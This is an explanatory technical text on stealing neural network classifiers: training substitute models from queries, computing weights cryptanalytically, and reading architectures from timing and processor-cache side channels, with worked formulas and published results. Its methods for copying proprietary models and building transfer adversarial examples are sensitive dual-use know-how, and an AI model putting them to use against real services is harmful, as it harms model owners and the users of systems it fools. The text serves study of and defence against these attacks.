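# Building substitute models of neural networks from side-channel leaks and queries

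## What the attacker wants and what the attacker can observe

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine learning model without being able to open the files that hold it. The attacker trains a network, called the substitute model, to imitate the network under attack, called the victim model. The victim might be a company's online image classifier, which labels pictures that customers send in, or it might run inside a car or a phone. Owners have reason to keep such networks secret. Training costs money, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run.

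An attacker can learn about the victim from its answers to chosen inputs, called queries, and from side channels. A side channel is a physical or system-level trace of a computation that reveals something about it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) lists power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, computation time and memory access patterns among these traces. Cryptographers studied them first, because they can expose secret keys. A query-only attack uses only the victim's answers. A hybrid attack combines side-channel information with queries, or with training on data that already has labels. Typically, the attacker learns the victim's design from the side channel and the rest through training.

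### Architecture and weights

A classifier is a function. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes; its prediction is the class with the highest probability. In a neural network two things fix this function. The architecture $A$ is the set of layers, with their types, sizes and connections. The weights $w$ are the numbers that the network learns in training. Together they give $f(x; A, w)$. In a simple network, layer $i$ computes

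$$h_i = g_i(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x,$$

where the entries of $W_i$ and $b_i$ belong to $w$, and $g_i$ is a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The architecture settles how many such steps there are, how large each $W_i$ is and which $g_i$ follows it. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits, and a final operation called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one.

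Training begins with random weights and a set of labelled examples. For each example it measures a loss, usually the cross-entropy

$$H(y, f(x)) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log f(x)_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is small when the network puts a high probability on the right class. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. All of these steps change $w$. None of them changes $A$, which the designer chose beforehand.

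The attacker's problem looks like ordinary training with two differences: the labels come from the victim, and the attacker does not know $A$. If $v(x_i)$ is the victim's answer to query $x_i$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{A \in C}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(v(x_i), f(x_i; A, w)\big).$$

The number of queries $n$ cannot exceed the query budget, and the candidate set $C$ contains the architectures that the attacker has not yet ruled out. Ordinary training can search over the weights $w$, but searching over the architecture $A$ is much harder because training does not adjust it. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* that an attacker who has only the answers to queries must enumerate architectures, train them and see which comes closest. They report that one earlier search took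 40 days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU) for a seven-layer network in a simple chain, with the number and types of layers already given.

A side channel shrinks $C$. Suppose the victim has ten layers, and each could be any of four types in any of five sizes. That makes $20^{10}$ possible architectures, about ten trillion. If a trace reveals every layer's type and the sizes of seven layers, and narrows the size of each remaining layer to two options, only $2^3 = 8$ architectures are left, few enough for an attacker to train them all. Real traces are messier. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), repeated patterns in a power trace can reveal the number of layers in a simple model, but the layers are harder to count on hardware that does many operations in parallel.

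The attacker also cannot fully determine $A$ and $w$ from answers alone, however many queries they send. Jagielski and colleagues give two examples. Multiplying all the weights leading into a ReLU neuron by a positive number $c$ and dividing the weights leading out of it by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Adding a neuron that never contributes to the output changes the architecture but none of the answers. From answers, then, the attacker can at most identify a family of networks with identical behaviour. A side channel does not share this limit, since an idle neuron may still take up time and memory.

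### Accuracy, fidelity and transfer

What counts as a good copy depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, separate a thief, who wants to stop paying for the service, from an attacker on reconnaissance, who wants to study this particular network before attacking it in some other way. The thief needs accuracy and the reconnaissance attacker needs fidelity. With $s(x)$ and $v(x)$ now standing for the classes that substitute and victim predict, and $y_i$ for the true class of test input $x_i$,

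$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) = v(x_i)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Accuracy compares the substitute with the truth, and fidelity compares it with the victim, mistakes included. Take ten pictures, five of cats and five of dogs, with the wrong answers in bold:

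| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Victim | cat | cat | cat | cat | **dog** | dog | dog | dog | dog | **cat** |
| Substitute | **dog** | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |

The victim classifies eight of the ten inputs correctly and the substitute nine, so their accuracies are 80% and 90%. They disagree on inputs 1, 5 and 10, which puts fidelity at 70%. This substitute would suit an attacker who wants to steal an accurate model, but not one who wants to find the victim's errors. That attacker would miss the errors on inputs 5 and 10 and wrongly expect one on input 1. Even a substitute with the same accuracy as the victim can have low fidelity. If it erred only on inputs 2 and 7, it would match the victim's 80% accuracy but agree with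 it on only six of the ten inputs.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that fidelity is practical for the attacker because measuring it requires only the victim's answers, not true labels. The attacker can therefore measure it on any data, though doing so still uses queries. The strictest form of fidelity is functionally equivalent extraction, where victim and substitute agree on every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like the task's data.

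Training on the victim's answers tends to fall well short of that limit, even when the attacker knows $A$. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They repeatedly trained networks on the same data with the same procedure, changing only random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks were about 90% accurate and agreed with each other on 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random choices raised agreement only to 93.7%, because the GPU introduces small variations. So, at least on this task, a perfect leak of the architecture would not let the attacker make a perfect copy by retraining.

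A third goal is to use the substitute to craft inputs that the victim misclassifies. An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ in which the change $\delta$ is small, often too small for a person to notice, but makes the model predict a wrong class. Most methods for finding $\delta$ need access to the model's internals. They use the same calculation as training, but compute how the loss depends on each pixel instead of each weight, and then change the pixels slightly to increase the loss. An attacker cannot do this on a victim whose weights are secret, but can easily do it on the substitute. Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool a similar one, so in a transfer attack the attacker makes them on the substitute and sends them to the victim. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, credit Papernot and colleagues with the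 first demonstration.

To measure transfer, a researcher starts with inputs that both networks classify correctly, alters them until the substitute misclassifies them, and counts how many the victim also misclassifies. The count depends heavily on how large a change the researcher permits. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings of twelve papers and found maximum changes ranging from 0.01 to 0.90, so a difference in transfer scores between two papers may have nothing to do with the quality of the copies. The count also depends on whether any wrong class is accepted or the attacker must produce one chosen in advance (a targeted attack), which is harder.

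A substitute that closely matches its target on ordinary images may match it much less closely under attack. In the same Fashion-MNIST experiment, agreement fell from 93.4% on test images to 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. These figures show how much two networks can differ on inputs outside the usual distribution. They are not transfer rates, because two networks can both misclassify an input and still disagree on its label.

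How useful a leaked architecture is depends on the attacker's goal. A thief can often do without it by choosing a capable architecture. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers typically pick one with at least the capacity they suspect the victim has. For fidelity, *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes knowing the architecture as helpful but not strictly necessary. The architecture seems most useful for transfer attacks. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which similarity between the substitute's and the victim's architectures played a key role in whether the attack succeeded. Some attackers want the architecture itself, because a novel design may be useful for a different task.

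### Forms of access

The table lists six forms of access an attacker may have, from queries that return the least information to the most direct access to the hardware.

| Form of access | What the attacker observes | Who might have it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | The predicted class only | Any user of the service | Fitting $w$, with little information per query |
| Top-$k$ scores | The $k$ most probable classes and their probabilities | Users of a service that returns them | Fitting $w$, with more information per query |
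| Full probabilities | A probability for every class | Users of a service that returns them | Fitting $w$, with the most information of the three answer types |
| Response time | How long the computation takes | Someone who can time the victim | Narrowing $A$, for instance its depth |
| Shared machine | Traces in shared hardware, such as the processor's cache | Someone who runs a program beside the victim | Narrowing $A$, sometimes to one architecture |
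| Physical access | Power use, electromagnetic emissions, traffic between chips | Holder of the device or a copy; insider at the host | Narrowing $A$; in some attacks, recovering part or all of $w$ |

An attacker who sees probabilities of 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog can tell that the input is close to the victim's decision boundary, which the hard label "cat" would not reveal. Jagielski and colleagues also list services that return the raw logits, which contain even more information than probabilities.

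Anyone who can query a model can measure its response time, but over a network that measurement includes network delays. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* therefore groups timing with cache attacks under software access, meaning that the attacker can run code on the victim's device, and finds that these two channels reveal only the model's architecture. Recovering the weights generally requires hardware access.

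Physical access is a realistic assumption, because everyone who buys a device with a neural network inside has a copy of the victim model. In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker takes one device apart and then attacks all the others that run the same model. For networks in data centres, *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names insiders at the hosting company and members of the team that designed the chip as people with physical access.

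### Why a hybrid attack needs more access

A query-only attacker needs an account with the service, inputs to send and enough budget to send them. A hybrid attacker who trains on the victim's answers needs all of that and must also be able to observe the hardware or the machine. An attacker can have either kind of access without the other. A customer of a cloud service sees answers but doesn't know which machine produced them. Someone whose program shares that machine may see traces in its cache without ever receiving an answer. *Shape and Substance* (2026) describes such an attack, which infers properties of other people's private inputs from shared hardware without access to the model's outputs.

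The attack of Hu and colleagues requires both side-channel observation and queries. In the first stage, the attacker passively watches the addresses that pass between chips and recovers the model's architecture without needing to read the data. To then produce working adversarial examples, the attacker must also be able to give the victim model inputs and see the results. This is not very difficult when the attacker has physical possession of the device. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who can give the device inputs, read its outputs and measure its emissions or those of a clone. Getting both kinds of access to a remote service is much harder.

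It is hard to say how much a hybrid attack gains by combining side-channel leaks with queries. A victim that reveals only its outputs is usually called a black box, and one whose architecture the attacker knows is called a grey box. A successful leak therefore turns a black box into a grey box before the attacker starts training the substitute. Joud and colleagues plausibly suggest that combining the two sources may make extraction easier. But if a hybrid attack then succeeds with fewer queries, it has replaced some of them with access to the side channel. Jagielski and colleagues call one attack that steals weights through a side channel "a much more powerful threat model" than that of other extraction papers. Oliynyk and colleagues leave side-channel attacks out of their comparison of 47 attacks on image classifiers, partly because the attackers' capabilities are too different to compare.

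## Training a substitute from queries alone

A hybrid attack is worth the extra access only if it works better than what an attacker could do with only an account with the service. In published experiments, query-only attacks have produced copies of image classifiers with accuracy within a few percentage points of the victim's, without using the victim's training data. The number of queries needed depends largely on how the attacker chooses the inputs.

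### The query loop and its loss

Most query-only attacks are versions of one loop:

1. The attacker collects or makes a first set of inputs.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains the substitute on these pairs of inputs and answers.
4. The attacker uses the results so far to choose new inputs, and returns to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

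Only step 2 uses queries. The attacker trains the substitute on their own computer and can repeat the training on the same answers as often as they like. According to Zhao and colleagues, step 4 reduces the total number of queries because earlier answers help the attacker design more informative inputs. Some attackers skip step 4 and send all their queries at once.

The loss in step 3 depends on what the victim returns. Write $v_k(x)$ for the probability that the victim gives to class $k$, and $s_k(x)$ for the substitute's. If the attacker sees only the hard label $c(x)$, the class with the highest $v_k(x)$, the loss for one input is

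$$L_{\text{hard}}(x) = -\log s_{c(x)}(x).$$

If the attacker sees every probability, the loss is the full cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{soft}}(x) = -\sum_{k} v_k(x)\log s_k(x) = -\sum_{k} v_k(x)\log v_k(x) + \sum_{k} v_k(x)\log\frac{v_k(x)}{s_k(x)}.$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the substitute, so training can reduce only the second. That second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the victim and the substitute give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

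Suppose the victim again gives a picture 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog, while the half-trained substitute gives 0.90 and 0.10. With the hard label "cat", the loss is $-\log 0.90 \approx 0.11$, and training makes the substitute even more confident. With the victim's probabilities as the target, the loss is 1.18. Its minimum is 0.69, reached when the substitute's probabilities match the victim's, so training moves the substitute back towards an even split.

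### Jacobian-based augmentation

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a substitute for transfer attacks. They assumed an attacker who sees only hard labels and has a small set of sample inputs. Querying with random noise did not work, probably because noise looks nothing like the data the victim was built for. They therefore made new inputs out of the old ones. If $S_\rho$ is the set of inputs in round $\rho$, the next set is

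$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, s_{c(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x s_{c(x)}(x)$ gives the rate at which the substitute's probability for the victim's chosen class changes with each pixel. It is one row of the substitute's Jacobian matrix, the table of these derivatives for all classes and pixels. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. With pixel values (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), derivatives (0.3, −1.2, 0.05) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the new input is (0.3, 0.4, 0.9). All the derivatives come from the substitute, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's internals. The attacker queries in the directions where the output changes most because more labels there help the substitute approximate the victim's decision boundary.

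These queries are closely related to adversarial examples. When the loss is $-\log s_{c(x)}(x)$, its gradient points in the opposite direction to the gradient of $s_{c(x)}(x)$. A step with negative $\lambda$ is therefore a step of the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute imitated the victim better when they switched the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. CloudLeak, a later attack, uses adversarial examples as queries.

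Their first victim was a handwritten-digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine learning service, had trained for them on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It was 94.97% accurate, and they did not know its architecture. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 150 inputs into 9,600 queries and 100 into 6,400. The substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but adversarial examples made on them fooled the victim 84.24% and 78.72% of the time.

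For traffic signs, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred to a victim that the researchers had trained themselves. One substitute was only 60.12% accurate, but its examples transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes that were 71.42% accurate. A substitute that is too inaccurate to replace the victim can evidently still produce adversarial examples that fool it.

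Doubling the set of inputs every round, starting from 100, would take 102,400 queries after ten rounds. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 3,600 by doubling for three rounds and then extending only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round. In a nine-round test on MNIST, the basic method gave a fidelity of 78.01%. Switching the sign of $\lambda$ raised it to 89.28%, and adding the random selection lowered it to 82.90%. Against digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services, 800 queries were enough for transfer rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Amazon's model, however, turned out to be a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network and easy to fool.

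These transfer rates are less impressive than they look. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. With 150,000 queries, at most 10.76% of its untargeted adversarial examples fooled the victim. Shi and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own attack, but other papers also report limits. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says Jacobian-based attacks have succeeded only on small datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that the copies these attacks produce are much less accurate than those from other attacks, because the method is meant to approximate the decision boundary,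 not to perform the task well.

### Natural images from another domain

An attacker who wants to steal a model needs an accurate copy. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) shows how to train one with ordinary photographs. The attacker, who doesn't know what the victim model's classes mean, sends it images from a large public collection and trains the copy on the probabilities it returns. The table gives the results for four victim models after 60,000 queries with images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

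| Victim's task | Share of its classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Substitute, random images | Substitute, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

The bird result is the most striking because ImageNet contains almost none of the 200 species. The attacker therefore trained the substitute mostly on pictures of other things, labelled with the victim's probabilities for each bird species. The substitute still recognised 68% of the birds in the test set. The victim's answers to irrelevant pictures probably reveal which shapes and colours it associates with each species.

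The last column shows what step 4 of the loop adds. Orekondy and colleagues trained a program to choose the next category of image. They rewarded it when the victim was confident, when the answers covered many classes, and when the substitute still disagreed with the victim. This worked very well when the attacker's collection included the victim's own training images. On birds, the substitute reached 68.3% after 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. The method helped only a little with an unrelated collection, which is the realistic case, and accuracy fell on the eye-disease task.

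They also measured how much accuracy the substitute loses when the victim returns less information. For the object classifier, a substitute trained on hard labels had 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of one trained on full probabilities. The factor was 0.91 with the top two probabilities, 0.96 with the top five, and 0.99 when every probability was rounded to two decimal places. In a test on a commercial service that recognises facial attributes, they spent $30 on queries and obtained a substitute with 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's accuracy.

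These results were obtained under favourable conditions. In the table, the victim and substitute are both ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, and both started training from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The attack does not require knowing the victim's architecture, but its best-known figures come from a case where the two architectures matched. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the attack also depends on the service returning the complete probabilities. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that, in a later test, the attack also worked with a different architecture, provided that both networks were pre-trained.

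The choice of query images matters too. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Their substitute reached 93.5% with queries from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. It reached 66.6% at most with pictures of house numbers, and 37.2% with MNIST digits. A house-number classifier was much easier to copy, and even random inputs produced a substitute that was over 84% accurate. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. Papernot and colleagues had failed with noise, but they used only hard labels.

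### Generated images

An attacker who wants to copy a model for rare medical scans may not have a suitable collection of images. Truong and colleagues replaced the collection with a generator, a second neural network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The substitute and the generator train against each other:

$$\min_{s}\,\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(v(G(z)),\, s(G(z))\big)\big].$$

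The generator learns to produce images on which the victim and substitute disagree, and the substitute learns to agree with the victim on them. The images only need to expose remaining differences between the two models, so they do not have to look like anything recognizable.

Training the generator requires knowing how the disagreement $L$ would change if the image changed, and this depends on the victim's secret weights. The attacker can estimate it by trial. They add a small random pattern $u_i$ to the image, query the victim again and see whether $L$ rises or falls. With $m$ such patterns and a small step $\epsilon$, the estimate is

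$$\widehat{\nabla}_x L(x) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this means estimating 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. The attacker can then use ordinary training to adjust the generator's millions of weights. But every image that trains the generator requires $m+1$ queries instead of one, which partly explains why these attacks need so many.

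The choice of loss also matters, because the gradients of the KL divergence shrink towards zero as the substitute gets closer to the victim, and the generator stops learning which images are difficult. Truong and colleagues instead summed the absolute differences between the two networks' logits (the raw scores before softmax), and the gradients of this sum do not fade in the same way. If the victim returns only probabilities, the attacker can estimate the logits from the logarithms of the probabilities, which equal the logits minus a constant that all classes share.

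With two million queries, the substitute reached 0.99 times the victim's accuracy on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.92 times the victim's accuracy with 20 million queries. Orekondy and colleagues give a price of one to two dollars per thousand queries for commercial services, so the CIFAR-10 attack would cost between $20,000 and $40,000. It would also be hard to hide from a provider that monitors queries. Truong and colleagues note that queries do not carry this cost if the victim runs on a device that the attacker has. Many hybrid attackers have such a device.

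According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), later attacks avoided gradient estimates, which take many queries, by giving the generator a different goal. One of these attacks, DFMS-HL, extended the approach to hard labels, but it started from synthetic images of random shapes, so it was not entirely data-free. *CaBaGe* (2024) used several generators and selected which of their images to send to the victim. When the victim returned probabilities, the substitute reached 75.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with the victim's 77.52%. Another version, for attackers who do not know how many classes the victim has, adds a class to the substitute whenever a new label appears.

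### Pre-training on diffusion-model images

Shi and colleagues use a diffusion model, which produces realistic images from text descriptions, instead of training a generator. For each dataset, they generated 200,000 images with prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The attacker first trains the substitute on these images, using the class names as labels, before sending any queries. The attacker then sends the victim a small selection of the same images, once each, and continues training the substitute on the victim's hard labels.

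Shi and colleagues used 5,000 queries to train a substitute with 81.51% accuracy from a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.92%. With the same budget, older generator attacks reached between 10.51% and 12.57%, roughly what guessing would give. Those attacks were designed for millions of queries, so the small budget put them at a disadvantage. But when Shi and colleagues allowed them 500,000 queries, their own attack was still at least 20.8 percentage points ahead.

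Most of this accuracy came from pre-training, which alone brought the substitute to 80.6%. The first 5,000 queries added about one percentage point, and 200,000 queries raised accuracy to 87.86%. Without pre-training, a substitute trained with 5,000 queries was only 47.9% accurate. Queries added more on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 of them raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.51%, but the victim's accuracy was 79.89%.

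The source of the accuracy may not matter to an attacker who only wants an accurate model, but it matters to one who needs fidelity, because the pre-training doesn't depend on the victim or its mistakes. The method also requires class names that a diffusion model can draw, such as "church" or "parachute". A factory's internal codes for defective parts would not work.

The transfer results suggest that the substitute is also useful for adversarial examples. With 150,000 queries and the 8/255 limit, 70.79% of Shi and colleagues' untargeted examples fooled the CIFAR-10 victim, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier attack they tested. For targeted examples, which must produce a chosen wrong class, the rates were 70.72% and 29.76%. Shi and colleagues also report a rate of 99.32% at 200,000 queries, which is hard to reconcile with 70.79% at 150,000, so the lower figures seem safer to use.

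### Query-only extraction in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often assume that the victim model reveals little information. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) gives its attacker only hard labels and tries to keep the query budget low, so that the attack stays profitable and hard to notice. Hard labels still reduce the substitute's accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 5,000 queries, the substitute reached 88.8% with probabilities, about seven percentage points more than with hard labels.

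With enough queries and suitable images, attackers now have little difficulty training an accurate substitute. *T2S* (2026) describes existing attacks as able to produce copies that perform comparably to the victim, given enough queries. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two standard attacks.

Querying with unsuitable images still produces inaccurate copies. In one experiment from *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the victim classified medical images of tissue, and the attacker queried it with everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image. The copies reached at most about 40% accuracy. The study describes this as evidence that extraction still works under a severe mismatch, but such a copy would be of little use to an attacker.

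The most impressive recent results for fidelity come from cryptanalytic extraction, which calculates the victim's weights instead of training a substitute to imitate its answers. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off at a particular boundary in the space of inputs. By locating these boundaries with carefully chosen queries, the attacker can work out the weights up to a scale factor, and must then determine on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. This last step, sign recovery, had been impractical with hard labels alone. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) introduced a more efficient method and completed the whole attack, with over 98% fidelity on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The victim networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. Commercial classifiers are vastly larger, and training a substitute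 remains the practical way to copy them.

Attackers also target language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses people who spread their queries over many accounts and train a model on the collected answers. It cites work from 2024 that recovered some of the weights of commercial language models by querying them.

### Choosing an architecture without a leak

Without a leak, attackers usually choose a standard network that is large enough. Truong and colleagues argue that the attacker needs only general knowledge of what works for the task, such as that convolutional networks suit images. They used an 18-layer ResNet for their substitutes. Orekondy and colleagues likewise recommend a fairly complex standard network, because they found that a substitute can copy a victim from another architecture family about as well as one from its own. They treat identifying the victim's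 architecture as a separate problem from copying its behavior.

Another option, suggested by Papernot and colleagues, is to train substitutes with several architectures and keep the one whose adversarial examples fool the victim most often. The number of extra queries depends on how the attacker chose the inputs. If they were photographs or images from a diffusion model, the victim's answers can be reused to train any number of substitutes. With Jacobian-based augmentation, each substitute is used to generate its own new inputs, so every additional architecture needs more queries. Comparing transfer rates takes further queries.

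The attacker can also try to infer the architecture from the victim's answers. Oh and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2018), with what amounts to a classifier of classifiers. The attacker trains many networks $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with different, known architectures and gives them all the same inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The answers of network $j$, placed end to end, form one long list:

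$$a_j = \big(f_j(x_1),\, f_j(x_2),\, \dots,\, f_j(x_m)\big).$$

Another classifier then learns to predict properties of a network from its list, such as the number of layers or the type of non-linear function. Finally, the attacker sends the same $m$ inputs to the victim and gives the victim's answers to this classifier. The victim receives only $m$ queries, and nearly all the work is in training the $N$ networks beforehand.

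The method works only if a network's architecture affects its behaviour in recognisable ways. The classifier can also identify only properties that the attacker's own networks had, so it cannot detect a type of layer in the victim if none of those networks contained it.

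## What side channels reveal about a network's architecture

Oh and colleagues' classifier predicts a network's architecture from its answers, while a side channel provides evidence about the computation that produced them. A network runs its layers in order, and each layer's type and size largely determine how long it takes, how much data it moves and how much energy it uses. An attacker who measures one of these quantities over time sees a series of segments and tries to work out which layer produced each one.

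### Why layers leave different traces

Two common types of layer show where the differences come from. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore has about 16.8 million weights and uses each of them once per image. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image or across the previous layer's output. Suppose it has $D_{\text{out}}$ filters, each $R$ values wide and high, and its input has $D_{\text{in}}$ channels (a colour photograph has three). If the output is $H$ values high and $W$ wide, the layer needs

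$$\text{weights} = D_{\text{out}} D_{\text{in}} R^2, \qquad \text{multiplications} = H W D_{\text{out}} D_{\text{in}} R^2.$$

A convolutional layer with 64 filters, 64 input channels, $R = 3$ and an output of 56 by 56 has 36,864 weights and performs 115.6 million multiplications. It does about seven times as much arithmetic as the fully connected layer but fetches less than a four-hundredth as many weights from memory. A ReLU layer has no weights. It does little more than read each value and write back the result, so it spends most of its time moving data.

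### Total running time

The simplest measurement is the time the whole network takes. If layer $i$ takes time $t_i$, the attacker observes only the sum

$$T = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_L.$$

This requires only the ability to time the victim. Deeper networks of the same family take longer, so $T$ can help an attacker choose between a few known models. But very different networks can have the same $T$. If the convolutional layer above had 128 filters, 128 input channels and a 28 by 28 output, it would still need the same 115.6 million multiplications. $T$ also depends on the processor, the software, the number of images the victim processes at once and whatever else the machine is doing. To recover the layers, the attacker needs a channel that shows what happens during the run.

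### The processor cache

A processor keeps recently used code and data in a small, fast memory called the cache. Programs on the same chip share part of it, so the victim's activity affects how quickly the attacker's program can read data. The attacker infers from these delays which parts of the cache the victim has just used. One standard technique, Flush+Reload, can detect when the victim uses a particular piece of code, but only if attacker and victim share that code in memory. Another, Prime+Probe, works without shared memory, but its measurements are coarser and noisier. Both techniques require the attacker to run a program on the victim's chip.

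Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used the cache to find the sizes of the matrices that a network multiplies. Software often performs a convolution by multiplying two matrices. The first has one row per filter, and the second has $D_{\text{in}}R^2$ rows. An attacker who knows both sizes can read off the number of filters and calculate their width:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\text{rows of the second matrix}}{D_{\text{in}}}}.$$

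$D_{\text{in}}$ is the number of filters in the previous layer, which the attacker has already worked out. If the second matrix has 576 rows and the previous layer has 64 filters, $R$ is 3.

The matrix sizes leak because mathematical libraries split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The normal block size $P$ is public or easy to find, so the attacker can count the blocks. OpenBLAS, one of the two libraries that Yan and colleagues studied, divides what is left at the end equally between the last two blocks, which are therefore smaller and quicker to process. With $q$ blocks, the size of the matrix in that direction is

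$$m = (q-2)P + 2\,\frac{t_{\text{small}}}{t_{\text{normal}}}\,P.$$

If there are five blocks, $P$ is 100 and the last two blocks each take 70% of the normal time, then $m = 300 + 140 = 440$.

This calculation needs at least one full block for comparison. If the matrix is smaller than two blocks, the attacker learns only a range for its size, but can often narrow the range by checking which values would make a valid network. Suppose the previous layer has 128 filters and the measurement puts the number of rows between 68 and 384. The number of rows must be 128 times the square of the filter width. A width of 1 gives 128 rows, which fits, and a width of 2 gives $128 \times 4 = 512$, which is too large, so the width must be 1.

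An attacker can also use the cache to detect shortcuts, which are connections that skip layers and add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's. The addition lengthens the gap before the next matrix multiplication. The two outputs must have the same dimensions, which helps the attacker find where the shortcut starts.

Some possibilities look the same in these measurements. A network can shrink an image with a pooling layer, which merges neighbouring values, or by moving the filters two positions at a time. Both change the matrix sizes in the same way. Cache Telepathy therefore produces a candidate set:

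| Victim | Possible architectures before the attack | Left with OpenBLAS | Left with Intel's MKL library |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a simple chain | More than $10^{35}$ | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50, with shortcuts | More than $10^{46}$ | 512 | 6,144 |

More candidates remain with MKL because it handles small matrices differently, which makes some of their sizes harder to determine. The numbers of candidates before the attack are conservative in that they leave out any uncertainty about how many layers there are and of which types. But Yan and colleagues also assumed that every convolutional layer has a multiple of 64 filters, and rounded their measurements accordingly. This assumption fits these two standard networks, but a layer with 100 filters would have been rounded to the wrong number.

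Cache Telepathy also relies on library code that the attacker can study in advance. Some services instead use a compiler that turns the whole network into a standalone program, with code specific to each layer. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this code leaks in another way. To use the cache efficiently, the compiler arranges each layer's computation into nested loops, and the arrangement depends on the layer's type and size. The inner loops produce a characteristic pattern of cache use, and the outer loops determine how often it repeats.

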